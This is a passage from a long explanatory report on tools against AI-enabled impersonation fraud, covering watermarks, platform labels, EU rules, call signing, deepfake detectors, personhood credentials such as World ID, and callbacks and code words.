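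The most widely used watermark is probably Google DeepMind's SynthID. Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) also names Apple, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as partners. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs' software to make the cloned voices that fooled their listeners.

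Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered the file, but not that anyone meant to deceive. If a detector finds no watermark, the file may be genuine, or it may come from another company's model, an older model or software that doesn't add one. Editing may also have damaged the watermark. EBU (2026), a review by the alliance of European public broadcasters, reports that SynthID failed on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

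These checks are of little use to someone answering the phone. OpenAI's tool needs an audio file of up to 60 seconds, which a parent listening to a frightened voice doesn't have. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, but it lets only approved organisations check text, so a member of the public who suspects that a scam worker is writing with ChatGPT can't use the tool.

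Each company's detector generally covers only its own products, so checking one suspicious image may mean trying several detectors. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked at 13 companies in August 2026 for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image made by the company's own AI. Google's check also requires an account, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*.

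### Whether platforms keep and show the evidence

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector. They would benefit more if social media platforms automatically read a picture's credentials and watermarks and displayed a label.

The industry reports good progress. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes the ability of different products to read one another's credentials as "emerging as a practical reality". Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo taken with their standard camera app. The phones also reached the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines.

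The Washington Post tested what users see by uploading a fake video with Content Credentials to several platforms. None kept the credentials, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "Altered or synthetic content", in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Indicator ran two larger audits. In the first, in October 2025, platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images or videos, or about a third. In the second, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the tester posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. All the platforms except Instagram had improved.

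Results depended heavily on which generator had made the content. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media standards body IPTC, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed Meta AI images that Instagram caught. These audits probably overstate how well labels would expose fraud, because they used mainstream generators from companies that have promised to mark their output. A criminal can use a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks afterwards.

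### What people make of labels

Labels can mislead people. In 2023, Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in five countries what different labels meant to them. People linked "AI generated" with how the content was made, and "deepfake" or "manipulated" with content meant to mislead. A platform that labels both a cartoon and a fake bank advert "AI generated" therefore tells people little about which one is dangerous.

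Labels can also mislead through the implied truth effect described earlier. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines but not others. In one experiment, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some headlines were willing to share 16% of the false headlines that had a warning and 36% of those that didn't. Some people had apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

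The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. People were then willing to share about 27% of the unmarked false headlines, presumably because they no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval. These labels were about whether headlines were true, not whether AI was used, so the effect of AI labels may differ in size.

Indicator's figures give a rough idea of how much a missing AI label should reassure people. Suppose 10% of the images someone sees are AI-made and platforms never label genuine images as AI-made. At LinkedIn's detection rate, an unlabelled image has about a 3.5% chance of being AI-made. At Instagram's rate, the chance is 8.7%, so a missing label should provide almost no reassurance. Few users probably know these rates.

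The opposite approach is to mark genuine photos and treat everything else with caution. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that nobody would need to label fakes if every real photo had a credential. It criticises Samsung, whose Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to photos with AI edits.

Many honest photos will have no credential for years, because they come from older phones or have passed through an app that removed it. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain, Feng and colleagues found that provenance information often helped people doubt deceptive media, but an incomplete or invalid record sometimes led them to disbelieve honest media as well. Credentials can thus cast doubt on honest photos that lack them, just as labeling some fakes may make unlabeled ones more believable.

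### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two duties for AI-made media. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations and professionals that use AI to make deepfakes must tell the audience that they have done so, and a similar duty covers some text on matters of public interest. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

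A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. That date has also passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The EU's marking duty concerns machine-readable signals, which people may never see, and the duty to inform audiences covers only certain material. The EBU review therefore overstates the rules when it says that all AI-generated or modified content has needed a label in the EU since 2 August.

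The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies comply with EU labelling duties. Indicator reports that by August, 82 signatories had agreed to build a public detector. A California law that took effect on the same day as the EU duties requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer such a detector. Massin, who represents Google in Brussels, warns that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the research on habituation makes the concern reasonable.

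Criminals will not label their deepfakes to obey the law, but labeling rules can still make mainstream tools less convenient for fraud and give platforms a signal they can use to filter content. Both effects depend on platforms reading the marks and on criminals having no easy alternative.

### Signed phone numbers

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, a trick known as spoofing. American phone companies try to stop it with STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards for signing calls. US rules required companies to adopt the standards by 30 June 2021, though some smaller companies had later deadlines.

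When someone makes a call, their phone company creates a digital record of the calling number, the number called and the time. The company adds a grade, called the attestation level, and signs the record. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to display a tick, show a warning or block the call. Evans's *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls* and ECG's *STIR/SHAKEN Compliance* define the levels below.

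| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number | A subscriber calling from their own line |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number | A call from an office phone system |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arriving from abroad |

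The check establishes that the caller ID matches the caller's telephone number, according to the US communications regulator (FCC, 2023), but none of these levels describes the person speaking. A fraudster who rents a number under a plausible company name can get an A, while a hospital calling through its switchboard may get only a B. If the recipient's phone then shows "verified" next to the fraudster's number, the system makes the impostor more convincing.

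Signing is more useful for tracing calls. Under a recent rule (Federal Register, 2025), phone companies must decide the attestation level themselves and sign with their own certificate. Investigators can then see which company vouched for a fraudulent call, without the recipient having to do anything.

It is hard to tell how much fraud this has prevented. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls fell 38%, from about 193,000 in 2019 to 119,000 in 2022. But they had already dropped to 157,000 in 2020, before the deadline, and rose slightly in 2021. Commsrisk's *31% of Americans Say They Get a Scam Call Every Day* adds that complaints can fall because people get tired of making them, since someone who receives a scam call every day is unlikely to report each one.

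Commsrisk also compares two measures of how many scam calls get through. Figures from YouMail, a call-blocking company, imply about two scam robocalls per American per month, while the 2025 Pew survey implies at least 11 scam calls of all kinds. Part of the gap must come from live callers, whom YouMail does not count. People may also be counting legal sales calls as scams. If so, fraudulent calls could become less common without people feeling any safer.

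In Britain, Ofcom decided in February 2024 not to introduce call signing for the time being. Signing would have solved Ian's problem with the fake Barclays call only if the fraudster had spoofed the bank's number.

### Branded calls, screening and bank apps

Branded calling adds a company's name, and sometimes its logo and the reason for the call, to the recipient's screen. A service first checks the business, and the phone network must then stop anyone else from using the number with that brand. TransUnion, which sells such services, describes call signing as a key part of this protection in *What Are the Attestation Levels for STIR/SHAKEN?*

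This comes closer to telling people what most of them want to know, which is whether the bank is calling, not whether a number is valid. It should help honest callers such as hospitals get their calls answered. But it protects people from impostors only if the real bank's calls always show the brand and customers know this. Otherwise a fraudster can call without a logo and say the system is down.

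Call screening software asks an unknown caller for a name and purpose, then shows the answer to the phone's owner, who decides whether to pick up. Automated calls often fail at this point, which spares people some decisions. But the software doesn't check whether the answer is true. A criminal's claim to be from the Barclays fraud team looks the same on the screen as a real employee's, and an AI voice can make that claim as easily as a person can.

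Some bank apps can confirm whether a call is really from the bank. In 2023 the British bank Monzo added a screen to its app that shows whether its staff are currently on the phone to the customer. With an out-of-band check like this, Ian could have tested the second call in seconds, without hanging up or finding another line.

At the average American wage used earlier, ten seconds are worth about 10 cents, compared with $1 for a check that takes 1 minute 45 seconds. Checking the routine message in the earlier invented table saved an average of 16 cents. Under those assumptions, a call with the same risk would be worth a ten-second look at an app but not a phone call to the bank.

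The customer still has to remember to check the screen while a stranger describes an emergency. The screen also covers only one organisation, so it can't verify a caller who claims to be from the police or to be calling from a grandchild's phone. A skilled fraudster might also say that hackers have compromised the app.

### Automated detectors

The remaining tools check the content itself for signs of fakery, so they don't need a mark or signature. Nvidia's detector, for example, scans video for statistical traces that AI leaves and estimates the probability that the clip is synthetic. The EBU reviewers got mixed results from a demonstration version.

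Detectors tend to do much worse outside the conditions in which their makers developed them. In a contest Facebook organised in 2020, the best score was 82.6% on public test videos but 65.2% on videos the organisers had kept hidden. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1, the scores of open-source detectors were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier tests. New generators leave different traces, and compression by phone networks and social media can hide them.

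The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. All of them correctly accepted a recording of a reporter reading aloud as real, but some also accepted AI-made audio. Most missed AI edits to real photographs, including one of an arrested woman that the White House had altered and posted.

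Even if a detector kept its laboratory accuracy, most of its alarms would be false if it monitored every call, because so few calls use cloned voices. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calls do. A good detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. A weaker detector, closer to how detectors perform in everyday conditions, catches 75% and wrongly flags 5%.

| Use of the detector | Clones caught, out of 100 | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alerts that are false |
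|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector, all 100,000 calls | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| Weaker detector, all 100,000 calls | 75 | 4,995 | 99% |
| Good detector, only 1,000 calls that ask for money or codes | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Weaker detector, only those 1,000 calls | 75 | 45 | 38% |

The last two rows assume that all the clones are among the 1,000 calls that ask for money or codes. Choosing the right calls to check improves the alerts more than choosing the better detector. Google takes a related approach on some Pixel phones, where an optional feature listens during calls for conversation patterns typical of scams. This resembles Levine's advice to focus on what a person says, not their manner. The feature could also catch scammers who use their own voices.

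False alerts lead people to ignore a detector, much as they led people to click past the browser warnings that Herley described. If a bad line causes a detector to rate a relative's voice "62% synthetic", the relative also has no quick way to prove that the voice is real.

### Which tools save people work

The tools that save recipients the most work act before a call or advert reaches them. When a phone company blocks a spoofed call or a platform deletes a fake advert, the recipient has no decision to make. But mistakes are then harder to notice, as with the flagged survey calls.

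Public detectors add work because people have to notice something suspicious, save the file, choose the right company's tool and interpret an answer that is often inconclusive. Labels with patchy coverage also add work for people who take them seriously, because they still have to judge every unlabelled post, and the labels do little for everyone else. Microsoft recommends letting users explore a file's edit history, which would help fact-checkers but is more than most people want to do while scrolling. Bank apps add less work. The customer still has to check, but the check is quick and its result is clear.

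A credential check is more useful when it benefits many people. A picture editor who spends ten minutes checking a photo's credentials can spare a million readers the trouble, and an insurer can build the same check into its claims software. Someone who gets a phone call from a supposed grandson has to decide within minutes whether it is real, with no editor to ask. Content Credentials offer that person very little, because they were made for files that people publish and pass on.

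## Tools that prove identity or personhood

Content Credentials help people verify files, but someone talking to a stranger on a video call or a dating site needs to verify the person. Several kinds of tools are meant to prove that a user is "real", which can mean that a live human is present, that the user is a particular named person, or that the user is one person with one account.

| Fact to establish | Typical tools | Fraud this can stop | Fraud this leaves |
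|---|---|---|---|
| A live human is present | CAPTCHA puzzles, liveness tests | Programs that open accounts in bulk | A human scammer |
| The user is a particular named person | Passport-and-selfie checks, digital identity wallets | Opening a bank account in someone else's name, posing as a colleague | Cheating under one's own name |
| One person has one account | Personhood credentials | One operator running hundreds of fake profiles, a banned user returning | A single convincing fake profile |

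A tool gives little protection if it proves the wrong fact. Ian needed to know whether the caller who took his passcodes worked for Barclays. The caller was presumably human, so a test for humans would have let the call through. Workers in scam compounds would pass the same test. Limiting each person to one account would hinder the syndicates more, because romance-baiting depends on contacting large numbers of people and dropping most of them.

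### Passports, selfies and liveness tests

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks new customers to photograph a passport or driving licence and then take a selfie. Software examines the document for signs of forgery and compares its photo with the selfie. A liveness test checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a recording. Some tests require the customer to turn their head, while others only analyse a short video. Criminals now use AI to attack these checks, so passing one is evidence of identity but not proof.

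The checks also collect more personal information than many services need, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials*. To keep out bots, a discussion forum only needs to confirm that each member is a person. If it asks for a selfie with a driving licence, it also collects members' names and dates of birth, which it then has to protect from hackers.

Identity and age checks sometimes reject honest people and accept people they should stop. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Pushes Banks to Rethink ID Verification* repeats a story that Pope Leo XIV called his bank in Chicago to update a phone number and was cut off because staff could not authenticate him. In another story, children fooled an age check by drawing moustaches on their faces. Neither story is well documented, but both kinds of error are familiar, and making a check stricter usually reduces wrongful acceptances but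 increases wrongful rejections.

Customers may also have to pass such checks repeatedly. A survey by PYMNTS's research arm and Trulioo, which sells identity checks, found that firms used them in an average of 4.4 workflows. A customer might therefore have to prove who they are when opening an account, changing a phone number and making a large payment.

### Why CAPTCHAs have lost value

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking every square that contains a bus, that a website uses to keep out automated programs, or bots. The search engine AltaVista introduced an early version in 1997, with blurred letters that only people could read, according to Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*. Websites used these puzzles to stop bots from opening free email accounts, posting spam or buying up concert tickets.

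Bot operators first got round CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve the puzzles, and AI can now solve many of them directly. In some newer versions, the user only ticks a box while software studies their typing and mouse movements. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University told Communications of the ACM that AI can imitate those too.

Bot operators can have a human solve a CAPTCHA for a fraction of a cent, according to Adler and colleagues. If the puzzle takes an honest visitor ten seconds, that time is worth about 10 cents at the average American wage, at least ten times what the attacker pays.

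CAPTCHAs are a greater burden for people who respond slowly or have a sensory or cognitive impairment. People who clear their browsing data to protect their privacy may face extra puzzles because they look more like bots. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that CAPTCHAs were no longer "feasible either technically or in terms of user experience". They can still slow crude bots, but solving one is now weak evidence that a user is human.

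Kevin Gosschalk, whose company sells verification systems, suggests that websites look for harmful behaviour instead of trying to decide who is human. His company benefits if customers think puzzles are outdated, but the suggestion makes sense for fraud because a human can do as much harm as a bot.

### Digital wallets and selective disclosure

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official documents in a form that other software can check. The issuer, usually a government body, signs the information cryptographically. With selective disclosure, the holder can prove one fact from a document and keep the rest private. Someone joining a dating app could prove she is over 18 without revealing her surname, address or date of birth.

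In one common design, the issuer combines each fact with a different random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is over 18, the holder reveals only that statement and its random number. The dating app recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The random numbers prevent the app from discovering her date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matches.

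If the holder shows the same signed list to two companies, the companies can compare records and work out that they dealt with the same person. A wallet can avoid this by holding many single-use copies. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder could then prove that she has a valid signature on a document saying she is over 18, without showing the signature. Migliardi warns that using one credential across many sites could still create a pattern of behaviour that identifies its holder.

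EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer their residents a digital wallet, but most will be late. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had delivered one. In early December, Gatis Ozols, a senior official at Latvia's digital ministry, said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on certification requirements. A country can release an app before it can be certified, which may explain why Ozols was more pessimistic than the September count would suggest.

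Ozols said the wallet would be optional and hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. It should help customers prove their identity to a bank, but it does much less for those who, like Ian, want the bank to prove its identity to them.

### How a personhood credential works

Some services don't need to know anyone's name but do need to stop one person from posing as a thousand. In 2017, for example, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to an American public consultation on internet regulation. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for such cases. A credential of this kind shows that its holder is a real person to whom the issuer has not already given one, and it does not reveal which person. The process has two stages, enrolment and use:

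1. Someone applies to an issuer. This could be a government that offers one credential to each holder of a tax number.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential. It keeps as little information as possible.
3. The person's phone stores the credential, usually with a secret number that the issuer never sees.
4. When the person joins a service, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
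5. The phone also gives the service a pseudonym that works only there, so the service can recognise a second sign-up by the same person.

In a typical design, the phone calculates the pseudonym as *n* = *F*(*s*, *v*), where *s* is the secret number, *v* is the name of the service and *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. A person always gets the same *n* at a given dating site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. At another site *v* is different, so *n* is different, and nobody can link the two without knowing *s*.

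Adler and colleagues require this privacy to hold even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The protection covers only the credential, so websites can still track people through their browsers or email addresses.

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break the best cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to involve something physical, such as a visit to an office or a passport that its holder once applied for in person. The cryptography is thought to be secure because there is no known efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. If someone found one, issuers would have to replace the affected credentials.

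Having a single issuer of credentials keeps the limit on accounts strict, but it lets one organisation decide who can take part online. If people can hold unlimited credentials, there is no limit on accounts. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each giving one credential per person.

A scam operation with 300 workers, about the size of the Myanmar division described earlier, would need 6,000 dating profiles to give each worker 20. If the dating site accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed one account per credential, the operation could have at most 1,500 profiles, or five per worker, and each ban would permanently use one up. That would make the fraud slower and more expensive, but five profiles each would still be enough to keep the workers busy.

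A personhood credential would not show that a user is who they say they are. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service could not use it to check whether someone creating a video avatar was copying their own face or another person's. The credential could only stop someone caught copying another person's face from coming back. It might also let honest people accused of being bots prove they are human without giving their names.

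### World ID

The best-known attempt to build something like this is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Some of the 2024 paper's contributors also worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not endorse any particular system.

World, known for its iris-scanning Orb, also lets people verify themselves with a selfie or a government document, and each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). "Verified with World ID" can therefore mean that someone visited an Orb or only that they took a selfie, which is much weaker evidence.

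In April 2026, World announced new or expanded uses of World ID with several companies. Docusign was testing it for people who sign documents, and the investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb in its office to verify employees. Okta, which makes login software, was planning a tool to confirm that a person is behind an AI agent. In October, World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks with cryptographic credentials, as Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

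The Zoom integration comes closest to addressing the fraud at Arup. It compares a photo taken when a participant enrolled at an Orb with a live selfie from their device and the video that others in the meeting see. According to World, a match confirms that the person on the call is the verified human the others expect. This goes beyond proving personhood because it concerns which human is on the call.

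If Arup's finance chief had enrolled and the company had required the check, a criminal imitating his face on screen should have failed it. But the employee would still have had to stop when no confirmation appeared, whatever excuse the fraudster gave. The check analyses only video, so it would not detect a cloned voice.

Axios reports that World has had trouble attracting ordinary users. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. World says World ID has been used more than 450 million times, or about 25 times per person. These sign-up and usage figures don't measure how much fraud World ID has prevented.

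### Regulators' objections to iris scans

In November 2025, Thailand's data protection regulator ordered Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's technology, to stop collecting iris scans and delete those of 1.2 million Thais. *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (Smalley, 2025) also reports that Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya had already banned the project. Kenya's regulator later confirmed that the company had deleted Kenyans' data after a High Court ruling, according to the OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026).

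Much of the dispute concerns consent. World pays people in its own cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned. Thai investigators found that most participants came for the money and did not understand what they were agreeing to, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026). OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) reports that the Philippine regulator objected to invalid consent, poor transparency and excessive data collection. If iris data leaks, people cannot replace their irises the way they would change a password.

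World describes its system as private because users can prove they are human without revealing who they are. That claim is about using the credential, whereas the regulators were concerned mainly with enrolment, when the company collects the scan.

These orders also expose a problem with limiting each person to one credential. To refuse a second application, an issuer has to keep some record to compare new applicants against. If it deletes all data on a person's iris, that person may be able to enrol again. Issuers can at least store the record in a protected form. An issuer that relies on tax numbers has less of a problem, because the government already holds those.

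### Verified badges on profiles

Tinder first tested World ID in Japan and is extending it to other markets, including the United States. Users who have visited an Orb can connect their account and display a badge. For a limited time, they also receive five free "Boosts", which normally cost money and show a profile to more people nearby.

A personhood badge on a dating profile is evidence that a human enrolled, but that person may still lie about being single, rich or in love. Scammers have as much reason as anyone to want a badge that makes a profile stand out. However, limiting the number of accounts per person would make it harder for one person to run many badged profiles at once.

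A missing badge is almost no evidence that someone is a scammer. Even if all 1.1 million North American users lived in the United States, they would be only about 0.4% of its adults. If 0.4% of honest Tinder users had a badge and no scammers did, scammers would be only 1.004 times as likely as honest users to lack one. If 5% of honest users had a badge, that figure would still be only 1.05.

On LinkedIn, a professional network, members can verify their identity or workplace, and which badge is more useful depends on the type of fraud. The freelancer Gallup interviewed had looked at the profiles of her supposed employer's staff before applying. Badges would have made it harder for scammers to invent those people, but could not have shown that the company was offering her a job.

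World says its Tinder badge leads to "higher-quality connections" but gives no figures for scams, complaints or successful matches. A platform could test whether badges reduce fraud by introducing them first in some randomly chosen cities and comparing how much money users lost to scams there and in other cities. It would also need to check whether people became less careful with badged profiles.

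### Whether people complete a check that works

Encrypted messaging offers some evidence on how people use a security check that is sound in theory. Apps such as WhatsApp give each user an encryption key. Someone who controlled the company's server could secretly substitute another key and read the messages. Two people can rule this out by scanning a code on each other's phones or reading a string of digits aloud over a call, which researchers call the authentication ceremony.

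Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested the authentication ceremony, in which two users check each other's encryption keys, in *Is that you, Alice?* with 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. When the researchers warned participants about threats but did not explain the ceremony, 14% found and completed it. When they also explained why it mattered, 79% did. Outside the laboratory, most users of these apps did not know about the option or did not use it, according to *How secure are your messages?*, a summary from the researchers' university, BYU.

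Even with instructions, checking one contact took about 11 minutes, which is worth around $6.30 at the average American wage. At that speed, checking 30 contacts would take five and a half hours. People would presumably get faster after the first few, but they would have no researcher reminding them to do it.

The same team then added prompts to Signal, another encrypted app, and simplified the procedure. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* reports that people completed it more quickly, but many were still unsure what it was for.

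People may be more willing to check a caller who wants their savings than to check for a spy on a messaging company's server, which few worry about. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt any tool that depends on users looking for a badge or opening a menu. An app could compare keys automatically and alert people only when one changes. But keys also change when a friend buys a new phone, so most alerts would be false alarms, like the browser warnings that Herley described.

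### Blind people and government identity checks

Stricter identity checks can shut out the people they are meant to protect from impostors. *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, the 2026 study of blind and low-vision Americans, drew on interviews and 219 Reddit posts about government identity checks. The paper reports 16 interviewees in some places and 13 in others. Many participants dealt with the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits.

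Several steps assume that the user can see. One woman had to leave the login page to find a one-time code in her email. The page expired before she returned and the system sent her a new code, so the same thing kept happening. Another woman could not get the software to accept a photo of her identity card, and lost access to letters about her benefits.

A man who did manage it first had AI software read aloud the text in each photo, to check that he had captured the correct side of the card. AI helps people like him pass identity checks, though it is also a reason the checks have become stricter.

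Going to an office was not much better. One participant had to bring a friend because the terminal had no braille or raised buttons, and she had to say her Social Security number, which the check was meant to protect, aloud where other people could hear. The study argues that inaccessible checks often make people less secure, because they can't go without their benefits and have to find another way through.

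Policy changes have added to the difficulty. In early 2025, the agency announced that it would stop verifying people by phone for many services, so they would have to verify their identity online or in person. It later exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. In 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to reach an office.

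Many participants relied on phone checks, but AI can now copy voices. One interviewee worried about who was calling her and had stopped answering unknown numbers after an attempted phone fraud and the theft of a relative's identity. She also had to prove her own identity to others.

The study can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers found the Reddit posts by searching for phrases such as "social security fraud" and "identity verification", which would be expected to turn up many complaints about fraud and failed logins. Some Reddit users who mentioned no disability described the same loops and repeated paperwork, but a blind person may also need to find a helper each time.

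The participants' experience also suggests that face scans don't have to exclude blind people. One man could use Apple's Face ID on his own because it guided him with sounds and vibrations. He found ID.me, which also scans faces to verify people for government agencies, much less accessible. Another participant once proved their identity to a trained employee on a video call, which worked well.

### Stolen, sold and unavoidable credentials

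Criminals who can't forge a credential may steal, rent or buy one. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts over to bots. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes each credential less valuable to a buyer, and requiring regular re-authentication makes it harder for the buyer to keep using it.

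World's experience in Thailand suggests a serious risk that fraudsters will gain control of other people's verified accounts. More than a million Thais had their irises scanned, most apparently for a payment in cryptocurrency, and some people who need money might accept a similar payment to hand over a verified account. Scam syndicates could also force trafficked workers to enrol and then control their credentials.

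Even an optional credential can become hard to avoid. Use of the EU's digital wallet will be voluntary, but people would have little real choice if their landlord, employer and bank all stopped accepting anything else. Those without a suitable phone or the right documents would face the same demand and might be unable to meet it. Online services might also start asking everyone for proof, even people who only want to read a discussion, because the check had become easy.

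### Whether one credential can replace many checks

Supporters reply that people already have to verify themselves too often, and that a reusable credential would reduce the work. One blind participant wanted the government to verify him once and store the result on his phone, which would send a secure token whenever a service needed proof. Okta promises proof that carries over between products, without "cumbersome re-verification".

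How much time a credential saves depends on how often someone uses it. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to enrol and ten seconds to use the credential, while an ordinary document check takes four minutes. The credential saves time overall from the sixth use. If it expires after a year and renewal takes as long as enrolment, someone who proves their identity four times a year would spend less time on the old checks. Short expiry dates protect against theft and sale, but they also reduce the benefit to honest holders.

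Services might also ask for proof more often. With these invented figures, and leaving aside enrolment, they could ask 24 times as often before the time the holder spends on checks each year returned to its earlier level. The holder might still mind the interruptions more than the time they take. A customer's patience may resemble the compliance budget that researchers found among employees.

Adler and colleagues argue that the alternative to anonymous credentials could be worse for privacy. If AI-driven deception overwhelms websites, sites may demand everyone's legal identity, and China's government has already proposed a national system that would link online activity to real names. An anonymous credential reveals very little by comparison. The argument is persuasive only if services accept the credential instead of a passport, and a company that profits from knowing its users has a reason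 to ask for both.

Reusing one credential also makes people depend on whoever provides it. The company Yoti halted its reusable digital identity app in Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing users could keep the app but would receive no updates, and that an appeal could restore it to app stores. If every service relied on one such app, its withdrawal could lock people out of all of them.

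Having several issuers, as Adler and colleagues prefer, would reduce that risk. Blind participants also asked for several ways to prove their identity, including help from a person, because any single method will exclude someone. These alternatives would make the system more complicated to run and give criminals more places to attack, but not having them harms people such as the woman who could no longer read her benefit letters.

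## Callbacks, payment delays and rules on who bears the loss

Some protections against impersonation work even if nobody recognises the fake or holds a credential. A person can confirm a request through another channel before acting, and a bank can interrupt the payment. If both fail, liability rules determine whether the victim or a company bears the loss. These rules also affect how much checking companies do for their customers.

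### Calling back on a known number

The usual advice about a suspicious call is to make an out-of-band check. In December 2026, for example, Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, told readers to verify unexpected requests for money or security codes through a phone number or app they already trust. The check has four steps:

1. End the contact. The caller can then no longer argue, apply pressure or pass the call to an accomplice.
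2. Use a number already held, such as the one on a bank card or in saved contacts. A number that the caller provides may lead straight back to the criminal.
3. Confirm the request itself, including the amount and the account. A supplier may truthfully say that it sent an invoice, unaware that someone has changed the account number on it.
4. Act only on what the other person has confirmed. Ian's callback to Barclays confirmed one call, but he let it count for the next one too.

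Calling back works even against a perfect copy of a voice, because it doesn't depend on how anyone sounds. A criminal can phone a mother in her son's voice, but to answer when she calls her son back, the criminal would also need control of his phone or number.

Criminals sometimes take over the number a victim would call back, for example by persuading a phone company to move it to another SIM card. More often they can give a reason not to call, such as a broken phone or an arrest. The person being impersonated may also not answer. At work, a callback can reach the right colleague and still fail if someone has deceived that colleague too.

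Callbacks also don't help when the person is invented. Someone who calls a fake match from a dating app will reach the scam worker who has been writing to them for weeks. Investment fraud, the largest source of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, often begins with a stranger too, so callbacks probably can't prevent much of that loss.

### Code words and second approvals

Families can agree on a secret word that a relative must give when asking for money in an emergency. The check takes seconds and works even if the relative is calling from a borrowed phone. The word has to be one that nobody could find on social media, and the person answering has to ask for it without giving hints.

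None of the studies described here tested code words. A frightened teenager may forget a word the family chose two years earlier. The family could then mistake a real emergency for fraud, so a wrong answer should lead to a callback rather than a refusal to help. A family also needs a new word if someone has said the old one to a suspected scammer.

Companies can require two people to approve a payment, but the benefit depends on whether they check independently. If each would miss 20% of frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only 4%, whereas the pair will still miss 20% if the second person approves whatever the first has approved. Two colleagues who attended the same fake meeting are not independent, because the same performance has persuaded them both.

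### A large transfer requested on a video call

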